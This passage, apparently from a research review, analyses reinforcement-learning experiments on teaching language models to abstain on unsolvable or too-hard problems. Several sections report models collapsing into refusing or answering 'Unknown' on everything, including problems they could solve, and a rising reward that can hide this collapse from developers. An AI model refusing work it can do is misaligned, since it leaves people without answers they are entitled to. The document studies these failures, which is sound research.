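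The table shows the percentage of solvable problems that each model solved, followed by the percentage of unsolvable problems that it detected. All the trained versions were trained for 120 steps.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 |
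| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 |

When training contained no unsolvable problems, adding the penalty cut the smaller model's detection of them from 68.8% to 4.2%. In that run, answering "unsolvable" could only lose points, and the model almost stopped doing it. Peng and colleagues call this "capability collapse", but the lost detection may not have been much of a capability. On solvable problems, the penalty applies only to false alarms, so a model that never raised one would never incur it.

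The maze results support this reading. On easy mazes, the untrained 1.7B model had a high detection rate and zero accuracy, as would a model that called nearly every maze unsolvable. After training with the penalty and only solvable problems, it detected no unsolvable mazes. The 4B model lost much less in the same run, and its detection rate of 44.4% was still above its starting level.

When the training set included unsolvable problems, the penalty had a milder effect. The 4B model's detection fell from 84.8% to 81.5%, while the share of solvable problems it solved rose from 60.6% to 62.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. In a shorter experiment, averaged over two runs, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points also lowered detection, from 75.8% to 69.4%, and raised accuracy only from 47.0% to 47.9%. Whether the higher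 accuracy is worth the lower detection depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with an invented solution.

### Can detection improve without unsolvable problems?

Peng and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that models cannot learn to detect unsolvable problems without training on some. Training on solvable problems only, with no penalty, raised the 4B model's detection rate from 38.8% to 62.6%. Adding unsolvable problems raised it to 84.8%, so about half of the total gain came without them. The share was larger for the 1.7B model, at 27 of 43 points.

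A model's detection rate could rise because it calls more problems of every kind unsolvable. As with the verdicts "derivable" and "underivable", the two scores of a model that ignored the premises could not add up to more than 100%. The 4B model's scores add up to 120.3%, so indiscriminate flagging cannot fully explain its higher detection rate. It could explain all of the 1.7B model's apparent improvement, because that model's scores add up to only 91.0%.

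The 4B model improved most at the number puzzle Game24. It detected 17.0% of the unsolvable sets before training and 92.0% afterwards, while still solving 83.0% of the solvable ones. Practice on solvable puzzles may have made its search more thorough, so a failed search became good evidence that no solution existed. It improved much less at detecting contradictions in competition mathematics, from 14.8% to 24.0%.

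The reward in this run may also have helped. The run removed the penalty but kept the calibration term, which rewards a model for admitting that a problem is beyond it. Peng and colleagues don't say that this term was active, but they cite the 1.7B model's results from this run, 45.5% overall accuracy and a 10.58% rate of giving up, as evidence for the benefit of their target τ, which would make no sense if the term had been off. Learning to write "Beyond my capabilities" instead of a wrong answer might have made the models more likely to write "unsolvable".

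The run therefore does not show that rewarding only correct answers improves detection. Song and colleagues' standard training used such a reward and made detection worse, though the two experiments also differ in their models, algorithms and problems. A run on the puzzles with only the accuracy term would show whether the improvement depended on the calibration term. Even then, the result may not generalize, since the same training made a Llama model much worse at detection.

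Other evidence suggests that some models need very little data to start abstaining. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem. They prompted a frozen copy of each model to abstain, then trained the original to match the copy's token probabilities on responses the original had written. This method, self-distillation, uses no reward and no labels. After ten updates, the models abstained more appropriately on seven benchmarks, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions did better than when trained on over a thousand examples. So these models could already recognise many missing premises and mainly needed training to abstain when they did, though that training still included one unanswerable problem and an explicit instruction to abstain.

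### When the mixture costs little, and when it fails

Several later experiments found no loss in performance on solvable problems. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trained models to notice when a premise was missing. Their detection rate on altered GSM8K problems rose from 45% to 71.8%, and they did better on complete problems. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learning to decline unanswerable questions did not harm performance on other tasks.

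In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises slightly improved results on hard mathematics and shortened the responses. But the mathematics test counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so it would miss much over-abstention. A model could abstain on seven attempts and still receive full credit for solving the problem on the eighth.

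*Omni-Persona* (2026) varied the share of unanswerable examples used to train a 3-billion-parameter model that answers personal questions from images and sound. Trained without any, the model abstained correctly on 0.6% of unanswerable questions. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples, it abstained correctly on 63.0%, but it also wrongly abstained on more of the answerable questions. A smaller share of unanswerable examples gave a better compromise.

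For models that search for information before answering, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found that adding unanswerable questions to training could lead to too many refusals or too few. A model trained from scratch with these questions declined to answer 52.2% of the time, which the paper describes as a "lazy refusal" collapse. A model given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning stayed overconfident and kept answering the unanswerable questions.

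## Why does training on a balanced set of logic problems often end in one answer for everything?

Making half of the training problems unanswerable does not always lead a model to give one answer for everything. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such a mixture, and it still solved a little under half of the solvable test problems. Liu and colleagues used the same balance with smaller models and deductive reasoning problems that required long chains of steps. After GRPO, all three of their models answered "Unknown" to every problem in one of the two datasets. At the start of training, all three could solve almost none of the solvable problems in that dataset, and two of them got nearly all their correct answers by writing "Unknown".

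### Chains of prices and chains of implications

GraphLA, the first dataset, consists of word problems about restaurant prices. A program generates each problem from a graph whose points are dish prices and whose links are equations between two prices. The main version has 15 prices per problem.

One published example asks for the price of a bowl of ramen at a restaurant called Harvest Table. It states only one price, 17 dollars for a crab cake there. Two crab cakes cost 286 dollars less than eight bowls of ramen at another restaurant, The Rustic Fork, so a bowl at The Rustic Fork costs (34 + 286)/8 = 40 dollars. That price is used to find the price of a burrito, and so on, until the ninth equation gives the answer, 10 dollars. Five more equations give prices that are not needed for the answer, and the statements appear out of order.

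The program makes a problem unanswerable by altering one link at a random point in the graph. In the published example, 14 equations connect 15 prices, but no statement gives any price outright. The question is what a spaghetti carbonara costs, and the correct answer is "Unknown".

Even this label depends on whether the premises include whole-dollar prices. If prices can be any positive amount, the equations allow any spaghetti price from about 40 to 59 dollars. If every price is a whole number of dollars, only one set of prices fits, and the spaghetti costs 42 dollars. The question doesn't say that prices are whole numbers, so "Unknown" is right. But a model that had learned that the program uses only whole-dollar prices could work out 42, and would be marked wrong.

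The two published problems also differ in that only the answerable one states a price. If the rest of the dataset follows this pattern, a model could recognise the unanswerable problems without any arithmetic, by checking whether a price is stated, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of careful deduction.

GraphLI, the second dataset, links everyday statements with if-then rules and other logical premises. The model has to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a conclusion can be drawn. In one problem, the conclusion is that if Clara celebrated a friend's birthday, then Xander had lunch at the cafeteria and David prepared slides. The premises imply that if Clara celebrated, David prepared slides and, through three other statements, that Tina voted in an election. They also include the rule that if Xander had lunch, Tina voted. The conclusion cannot be drawn, because Tina could have voted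 without Xander having lunch. It would follow if the rule were instead that if Tina voted, Xander had lunch.

Liu and colleagues set the reasoning depth of GraphLI to 15 and add five irrelevant links to each problem. Some problems are easier than this depth implies, as the published answerable example takes only six steps to prove. A model can also get half of the answers right by guessing, which it cannot do with the prices in GraphLA.

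### Results before and after training

Before training, the models received instructions to reason step by step and, on GraphLA, to write "Unknown" if the premises did not determine the price. Qwen2.5-3B solved 0.7% of the answerable GraphLA problems, about 2 of the 297 in the test set. Even a model that gets most steps right will usually fail on a long chain. If it got each step right 70% of the time, it would complete 24% of chains with four steps, 8% of those with seven and under 1% of those with 14.

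Liu and colleagues then compared SFT, GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO with two other methods. *Easy-to-hard* training applies GRPO to simpler problems first, and ANCHOR, their own method, adds a correct derivation to each group of answers. The tables give the percentage of answerable problems that each model got right, then the percentage of unanswerable ones.

**GraphLA (prices)**

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
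|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 / 18.9 | 0.0 / 16.8 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| SFT | 7.7 / 99.7 | 4.0 / 31.6 | 33.3 / 99.7 |
| GRPO | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 4.7 / 98.0 | 5.1 / 100.0 | 23.2 / 99.7 |
| Easy-to-hard | 99.0 / 89.2 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 99.3 |
| ANCHOR | 39.4 / 91.9 | 22.9 / 98.3 | 99.3 / 99.3 |
| ANCHOR with easy-to-hard | 97.6 / 99.7 | 29.3 / 96.6 | 98.7 / 99.7 |

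**GraphLI (implications)**

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 / 58.6 | 20.0 / 47.6 | 51.6 / 42.1 |
| SFT | 60.6 / 46.2 | 47.1 / 53.8 | 47.1 / 50.3 |
| GRPO | 61.3 / 38.6 | 71.6 / 49.7 | 72.9 / 84.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 100.0 / 0.0 | 56.1 / 60.0 | 65.8 / 62.8 |
| Easy-to-hard | 94.8 / 82.8 | 88.4 / 85.5 | 82.6 / 99.3 |
| ANCHOR | 77.4 / 79.3 | 86.5 / 79.3 | 98.1 / 73.1 |
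| ANCHOR with easy-to-hard | 99.4 / 62.8 | 95.5 / 92.4 | 92.9 / 91.7 |

On GraphLA, GRPO alone made every model abstain on every problem. Liu and colleagues tried three learning rates, which control how far each update moves the model, so a single bad setting is unlikely to be the cause. After initial SFT, the models got a few prices right, but GRPO did not improve on that.

GRPO did better on GraphLI. Qwen3-1.7B's two scores add up to 157%, well above the 100% that a model could reach while ignoring the premises. Qwen2.5-3B's scores add up to 99.9%, so there is no sign that its verdicts depended on the premises. After SFT followed by GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B answered "Yes" to every problem, the opposite of its behaviour on GraphLA. A balanced training set can therefore produce collapse to either answer.

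### How "Unknown" takes over

Liu and colleagues sampled five answers to each problem. Suppose a model responds to the ramen problem with three wrong prices and two answers of "Unknown". All five are wrong, so every advantage is 0, and training doesn't discourage the wrong abstentions.

Suppose the model answers the spaghetti problem five times, inventing a price in four answers and saying "Unknown" in the other. "Unknown" is correct and gets a reward of 1, while each invented price gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. "Unknown" then has an advantage of +2 and each invented price has an advantage of −0.5, so training makes the model more likely to abstain.

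If the model cannot tell the two problems apart, it also becomes more likely to abstain on the ramen problem. Abstaining is wrong there, but the group contains no correct price that would earn more, so training does not correct the mistake. Eventually the model answers "Unknown" every time, which is always wrong for the ramen problem and always right for the spaghetti problem. All answers within each group then earn the same reward, so neither group provides a training signal. Only a small penalty for moving away from the starting model remains, and in these experiments it was too weak to undo the collapse.

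Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to early training in which failures dominate, and point out that a group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no learning signal. The rest of this account, that "Unknown" spreads from unsolvable to solvable problems, is an inference, though a similar experiment provides direct evidence of such spillover. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how much an update on one Datalog problem changes a model's verdict on others. In their version of Qwen2.5-3B, an update on a derivable problem moved the verdict on underivable problems 1.03 times as much as an equal update on another underivable problem. However, their model had learned to state its verdict first, whereas Liu and colleagues' models reason before answering, so the spillover in GraphLA may be weaker.

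Judging by the models' success rates before training, the training signal was uneven. If every problem had the average success rate, a group of five answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-3B would include both right and wrong ones for about 3% of the solvable GraphLA problems and 65% of the unsolvable ones. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures would be 0% and 60%.

Qwen3-1.7B is harder to explain, because it began at 0.7% on both solvable and unsolvable problems and still collapsed to "Unknown". This may have happened because "Unknown" is the right answer to every unsolvable problem, while each solvable problem needs its own calculation. A model that guesses "Unknown" correctly learns an answer that works on half of the training set, but guessing a price correctly helps little with other problems. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

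The size of the reward for abstaining can also cause collapse, but it probably didn't here. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of their size. Doubling the reward for a correct "Unknown" would leave the advantages at +2 and −0.5.

### Where silent groups are not enough

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) confirms in a simulation that learning can stop when all the answers in a group receive the same reward. The easy problems in the simulation contain only easy decisions, and the hard ones contain four difficult decisions. After three passes through the data, GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on the easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on the hard ones, because almost every group of answers to a hard problem was entirely wrong. The simulation compares easy with hard problems rather than solvable with unsolvable ones, so it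 explains why a model fails to learn but not why it gives every problem the same verdict.

Two results in Liu and colleagues' tables also suggest that silent groups are only part of the explanation. After SFT, Qwen3-1.7B solved 33.3% of the answerable GraphLA problems. If it had that success rate on every problem, 86% of its groups would have contained both right and wrong answers, giving GRPO plenty to learn from. But its accuracy on these problems fell to 23.2% after GRPO. One possible reason is that the 33.3% average combines short chains that the model nearly always solved with long ones that it never did, both of which would produce silent groups. Scores by depth after SFT would show whether this happened.

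The collapse of Qwen2.5-3B on GraphLI needs a different explanation. There are only two possible answers, and the model gave each of them often, so most groups must have contained both at first. If a model cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart, training pushes it towards "Yes" on derivable conclusions and towards "No" on underivable ones, and the two pushes nearly cancel out. A slight imbalance can then decide the direction. The training set had 2,702 answerable and 2,614 unanswerable problems, and after SFT the model already leaned towards "Yes". Once it gave that answer every time, no group provided a training signal, so training could not move it back. This too is an inference, since Liu and colleagues do not explain why the model collapsed.

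The opposite results on the two datasets are consistent with this explanation. On GraphLA, a correct price is rare and "Unknown" is easy to write, so the models moved towards "Unknown". On GraphLI, the two verdicts are equally easy to write, so chance and small biases matter more.

A balanced set does not always lead to collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-3B on derivable and underivable twins, and when the reward for a checked closure was generous, the model ended up giving correct verdicts on at least 97% of each kind. SFT had already taught it to produce valid closures on 77% of its attempts, or 66% on the harder version of the task, so the honest answer earned a reward often enough from the start. They also cite Gangwani and Bansal's *Logic-verified GRPO* (2026), a milder case in which GRPO with a reward for the final answer slightly reduced a model's recognition of the "unknown"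 class in logic problems.

### Adding a correct derivation to every group

ANCHOR removes the silent groups by giving the model a correct answer to learn from. For each training problem, Liu and colleagues add a correct derivation to the model's five sampled answers and treat it as if the model had written it. If the problem is unanswerable, the derivation ends in the correct abstention.

All five sampled answers to the ramen problem were wrong. With the correct derivation added, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.373. The derivation has an advantage of +2.24 and each of the model's own answers has −0.45, so training now discourages "Unknown" on this problem as well as the wrong prices. The advantages are the same if the model has already collapsed and all five answers are "Unknown", so training no longer stalls in the collapsed state.

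Liu and colleagues prove that the added derivation contributes this term to the update:

(*Â* / (*G* · |*y*|)) · Σₜ αₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍before *t*₎)

- *x* is the problem and *y* is the added derivation, which has |*y*| tokens. *y*ₜ is its *t*-th token.
- π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍before *t*₎) is the probability that the model gives to that token after reading the problem and the earlier part of the derivation.
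- ∇ log π is the change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest.
- *G* is the size of the group, here 6, and *Â* is the derivation's advantage.
- αₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the group was sampled. It becomes 0 once this ratio exceeds 1.2.

The update in SFT is the average of ∇ log π over the tokens of an example answer. ANCHOR's extra term is the same average with different weights, so it trains the model to imitate the derivation. The imitation is stronger when more of the model's sampled answers are wrong. At the start of an update, when every αₜ is 1, the weight is 2.24/6 = 0.37 if all five sampled answers are wrong, 0.07 if four are right, and 0 if all five are right.

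SFT lacks the negative advantages that ANCHOR gives the model's own wrong answers, and these seem to matter. Liu and colleagues used correct derivations in both methods, but Qwen2.5-3B reached only 7.7% on the answerable GraphLA problems with SFT, compared with 39.4% with ANCHOR. They also state that ANCHOR becomes identical to SFT if a group contains only the added derivation. However, under their formula, a lone answer's reward equals its group's mean, so its advantage is 0. The claim therefore holds only if some other rule makes the advantage positive.

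The limit on αₜ slows the imitation. If the model gives a token of the derivation a probability of 1%, the term for that token has no effect once the probability passes 1.2%, until the model samples new answers. A derivation in an unfamiliar style could therefore take many steps to learn.

Liu and colleagues argue that ANCHOR makes training more stable, because on GraphLI its updates quickly shrank while GRPO's remained noisy, especially for Qwen3-1.7B. But the Qwen3-1.7B run was GRPO's most successful, with an overall accuracy of 78.3%, so noisy updates were not a reliable sign that the model had failed to learn.

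The method needs a complete correct derivation for every training problem. The programs that generate GraphLA and GraphLI can supply one, but most real problems come with at most an answer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* relaxes this requirement by showing the model explanations that may contain errors and training it only on the guided answers that are correct. In its simulation, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 0.0% to 99.5%, with an average of 7.4 accepted answers per run. So few were enough because the same difficult decisions recurred in many problems, as they might in a synthetic logic dataset but not in an ordinary collection of questions.

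Liu and colleagues also looked for fixes that do not give the model the derivation. Heuristics based on entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, gave no useful learning signal on either dataset. Rewards for individual reasoning steps were difficult to design, and one that suited the price equations did not suit the logic problems.

### Starting with easier problems

Easy-to-hard training starts with problems the model can sometimes solve, without showing it any derivations. For GraphLA, Liu and colleagues first used problems with five prices, each between 5 and 20 dollars, and then moved to the full 15. For GraphLI, they began with a depth of 2 to 5. By the time a model reaches the long problems, it should solve enough of them to produce groups with both right and wrong answers.

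The first set matters so much because even a modest increase in the length of the problems can remove most of the training signal. The longest chain has four equations in problems with five prices, seven in those with eight and 14 in those with 15. A model that gets 70% of steps right would answer correctly at least once in five attempts on 75% of the four-step problems, 35% of the seven-step ones and 3% of the 14-step ones.

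The experiments were similarly sensitive to the difficulty of the easy set used first. Qwen2.5-3B succeeded when that set had five prices but failed completely when it had eight, because eight was already too hard. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both and learned faster after starting with eight. Qwen3-0.6B ended at 0% on the answerable problems even with five. Someone using this method therefore has to choose an easy set for each model, though a short test of the model's success rate beforehand could rule out the worst choices.

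Easy-to-hard training changes the problems but not the reward. Another approach changes the reward during training to address a different failure, in which the model tends to make unsupported claims.

### Which repair works better?

ANCHOR beat GRPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, but easy-to-hard training beat ANCHOR in four of the six. Liu and colleagues list both methods as baselines, so their results only partly support their conclusion that ANCHOR consistently outperformed the baselines. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent.

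| Dataset and model | GRPO | Easy-to-hard | ANCHOR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLA, Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 | 94.1 | 65.7 | 98.7 |
| GraphLA, Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| GraphLA, Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0 | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| GraphLI, Qwen2.5-3B | 50.3 | 89.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| GraphLI, Qwen3-0.6B | 61.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 94.0 |
| GraphLI, Qwen3-1.7B | 78.3 | 90.7 | 86.0 | 92.3 |

ANCHOR's best result is on GraphLA with Qwen3-1.7B, which went from complete collapse to 99.3%. On the same dataset, Qwen2.5-3B trained with ANCHOR still abstained or answered wrongly on about 60% of the answerable problems, while easy-to-hard training almost eliminated these errors. ANCHOR clearly beat easy-to-hard training only for Qwen3-0.6B on GraphLA, where the model solved just 22.9% of the answerable problems. Using both methods gave the best result in four cases, so they seem to help in partly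 different ways.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the models made. On GraphLI, ANCHOR raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on answerable problems from 72.9% under GRPO to 98.1%, but lowered it on unanswerable ones from 84.1% to 73.1%. The model became better at deduction but more likely to assert conclusions that do not follow. Qwen2.5-3B had a stronger bias of this kind after training with both methods. It wrongly accepted the conclusion or otherwise failed on 37% of the unanswerable problems. If a false conclusion does more harm than an unnecessary abstention, easy-to-hard training was the better choice for both models on GraphLI.

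The smaller differences may be due to chance. GraphLI has only 300 test problems, so the gap between 87.0% and 83.0% for Qwen3-0.6B is 12 problems. Liu and colleagues report one figure for each combination and no measure of variation between runs, which can be large in this kind of training. When Bottman and Oblomkov repeated a Datalog run three times, changing only the random seed, the final model judged 20%, 36% and 47% of underivable problems correctly.

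The collapse on GraphLA is much better supported than the ranking of the repairs, because it occurred in all three models and left no correct prices. However, all three are Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters. A larger model that could already follow a chain of 14 equations would start with many more mixed groups, so it might not collapse under the same training.

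## When does a reward for abstaining teach a model to abstain on everything?

In GraphLA, "Unknown" was the correct answer to half of the problems. A model can also learn to abstain on everything when every problem has an answer, if abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. Researchers use such rewards to stop models from guessing at problems that are too hard for them. The right reward is easy to calculate for a model that knows its chance of success, but training is less predictable. Several experiments produced models that abstained even on problems they could solve.

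### The break-even point

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs λ points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), or (1 + λ)*p* − λ. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits this threshold to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input. With λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. Answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 points when the model has a 90% chance of being right, and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 when it has a 60% chance. Kalai and colleagues write the same rule in terms of the threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

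Some experiments use a different scale, with 1 point for a correct answer, *c* for abstaining and 0 for an error. Answering then earns a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is above *c*, so *c* = 0.8 gives the same threshold as λ = 4.

Telling a model in the prompt that wrong answers are penalized often has little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for an error. With a 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. None of the models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, although they got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. A few were more cautious on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%. Training a model with the penalty has a much larger effect and sometimes makes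 it abstain too often.

### Why the right rule can mislead a weak model

Chow's rule treats *p* as fixed and considers one problem at a time. During training, *p* can rise with practice, but only on problems that the model attempts. A model with a 10% success rate initially scores higher by taking 0.4 points for abstaining, even if practice would have raised its success rate to 90%. The model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to abstain on hard problems can make it abstain on easy ones.

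The effect is strongest early in training, when *p* is low on most problems. Suppose λ = 1 and a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. A weak model produces many groups like this and few with a correct answer, whose higher reward could lower the advantage of abstaining.

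In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result the "abstention trap". They sampled answers to general-knowledge questions from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Among the groups that could affect abstention, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common. When they trained with λ = 1, accuracy fell early at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question, which left only silent groups.

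However, abstaining on nearly every question can be reasonable. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with λ = 10, and it abstained on 99.6% of them. The threshold for answering was 91% accuracy. The most selective of their other medical models fell short of that, getting 87% right on the 7% of questions it answered. Abstaining on nearly everything was therefore probably close to the best policy for a model this weak. To show that a collapse is harmful, researchers need evidence that the model could still have answered some problems with accuracy above the threshold.

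### A maze in which giving up is always a mistake

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a case where always abstaining is clearly wrong. An agent in a maze can head for a goal, which earns 1 point, or take an unobstructed path to a safe square, which earns *c*. Hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. The agent can always reach the goal within the 50 steps allowed, so once fully trained it should never need the safe square. The agent is a small image-processing network with 4 million parameters, not a language model.

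They trained the agent with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. With *c* = 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square and made many errors. With *c* = 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. At all tested values of 0.3 or more, it learned to go to the safe square every time. GRPO also collapsed at 0.4, the only value reported for it. Bonuses for varied behaviour did not help.

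Arora and colleagues explain why the agent cannot easily recover. Let *p*_S, *p*_F and *p*_E be the probabilities of success, fallback (here, the safe square) and error on one problem. Standard training raises the expected reward, *p*_S + *c* · *p*_F. They prove that as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other two.

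Suppose three adjustable numbers, called logits, determine the probabilities of success, fallback and error, and raising one makes its outcome more likely. If those probabilities are 0.1%, 99% and 0.9%, and *c* = 0.4, the gradient is +0.0006 for the success logit and +0.003 for the fallback logit. Training therefore barely encourages success and still pushes the agent further towards fallback.

### An objective that keeps pulling towards success

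Arora and colleagues replace the expected reward with

(1 − *c*) · log *p*_S + *c* · log(1 − *p*_E).

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by falling back. The gradient of log *p*_S is the gradient of *p*_S divided by *p*_S, which cancels the factor that made the signal vanish when success was rare. In the example above, the gradient for the success logit becomes +0.60, about a thousand times larger than before. The gradient for the fallback logit becomes −0.59, so fallback becomes less likely.

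The method, GracefulRL, estimates this gradient from a group of responses. Leaving out a smoothing constant, each success receives (1 − *c*) divided by the number of successes. Every response that is not an error also receives *c* divided by the number of such responses. Take a group with one success, four fallbacks and three errors, again with *c* = 0.4:

| Response | Advantage, expected reward | Advantage, GracefulRL |
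|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.675 | +0.555 |
| Fallback | +0.075 | −0.045 |
| Error | −0.325 | −0.125 |

A single success here turns the encouragement to fall back into slight discouragement. But if a group contains no success, GracefulRL still favours fallback over error, and if every response is a fallback, the model learns nothing from that group. The proof that the gradient does not vanish applies to the exact gradient, not to estimates from small groups. In the maze, GracefulRL itself collapsed at *c* = 0.8 with 16 or 32 attempts per group, but not with 64.

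The new objective also has a different optimum from Chow's rule. If a model's attempts at a problem succeed at a fixed rate *q* below *c*, the model maximizes the formula by attempting the problem with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*). With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, that probability is 22%, whereas under Chow's rule the model should never attempt the problem.

In mathematics, RLOO with *c* = 0.4 made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the model ended up solving 21% of the problems and abstaining on 58%. Arora and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base at five values of *c*, with a sentence in each prompt indicating how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the error rate was 79.1% with the prompt to always attempt an answer (*c* = 0) and 8.9% with the most cautious prompt (*c* = 0.8), while the success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the cautious prompt.

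The model made far fewer errors and lost few solutions, but it was less cautious than *c* = 0.8 implies. Its success rate was at most 17.8%, so at most two thirds of its answers were correct, below the 80% threshold. On the scale used in training, it scored at most 0.76 points per problem, while abstaining on everything would have scored 0.80. For someone who wants solutions as well as few errors, the model's behaviour is better than the policy that maximises the score.

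In Minesweeper, where falling back means surviving without clearing the board, GracefulRL with *c* = 0.5 even raised success. A 4-billion-parameter model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% after training with no reward for fallback. RLOO collapsed again. Another possible remedy ties the fallback reward to the model's current success rate. In mathematics, with the reward set at 0% to 80% of that rate depending on the prompt, both Qwen3 models eventually almost stopped abstaining, which is the opposite failure.

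### When a rising reward hides the collapse

Che and colleagues analyse a model that first decides whether to answer. They show that it will drift towards refusing everything under three main conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's mean accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The decisions for different questions depend on shared parameters with a limited ability to separate easy questions from hard ones.
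- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training, so a model that abstains gets no feedback on the answer it would have given.

With a separate adjustable number for each question, the hard questions could not affect the easy ones, and the model would approach Chow's rule.

The law predicts that the average reward in the training log will start below zero, because the model makes too many errors, and rise towards zero as the model answers fewer questions. The gap below zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, so an average reward of −0.10 at step 100 should become about −0.05 at step 200 and −0.01 at step 1,000. A model that refuses everything scores exactly zero, so a developer could mistake this rise for improvement. A developer can detect the problem by logging the share of questions answered, or by checking whether the reward ever rises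 above zero.

Many training methods include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. This penalty may not stop the collapse, because it weakens along with the reward's effect as the model answers less often. If *a* is the probability of answering, both the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), so both become tiny when *a* falls to 0.001.

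As the model drifts, the KL penalty's pull toward the starting model grows relative to the reward's push toward abstaining, but only slowly. Suppose one logit sets the probability of answering for all questions, the model starts by answering 88% of them, and a quarter of its answers are right. With λ = 1, each answer loses 0.5 points on average. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.01, the pull and push balance only after the logit has fallen by 50, when the probability of answering is about 10⁻²¹. Measuring the KL divergence in the other direction would preserve the pull, but standard training does not do this.

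GRPO can also override the intended penalty, λ. If seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The effective penalty is then 1, so training favors answering when the success rate is above 0.5. If λ were set to 4.5, training would encourage answers with success rates between 0.5 and 0.82, even though they lose points on average under the intended reward.

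Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. The model had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse". They tracked 500 easy questions on which the model was highly accurate. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. These results are direct evidence that abstention can spread from hard questions to easy ones, which for GraphLA was only an inference.

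A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10 but recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Collapse can be temporary, though few developers would keep training for that long. Both models are from the same family, and the experiments did not test refusals written in the model's own words, which could follow a long chain of reasoning.

### Penalties that worked, and some that worked eventually

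Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with λ = 1 in *TruthRL* and saw no collapse. On a factual benchmark with retrieved documents, training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. The thresholds in the table follow from Chow's reasoning.

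| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
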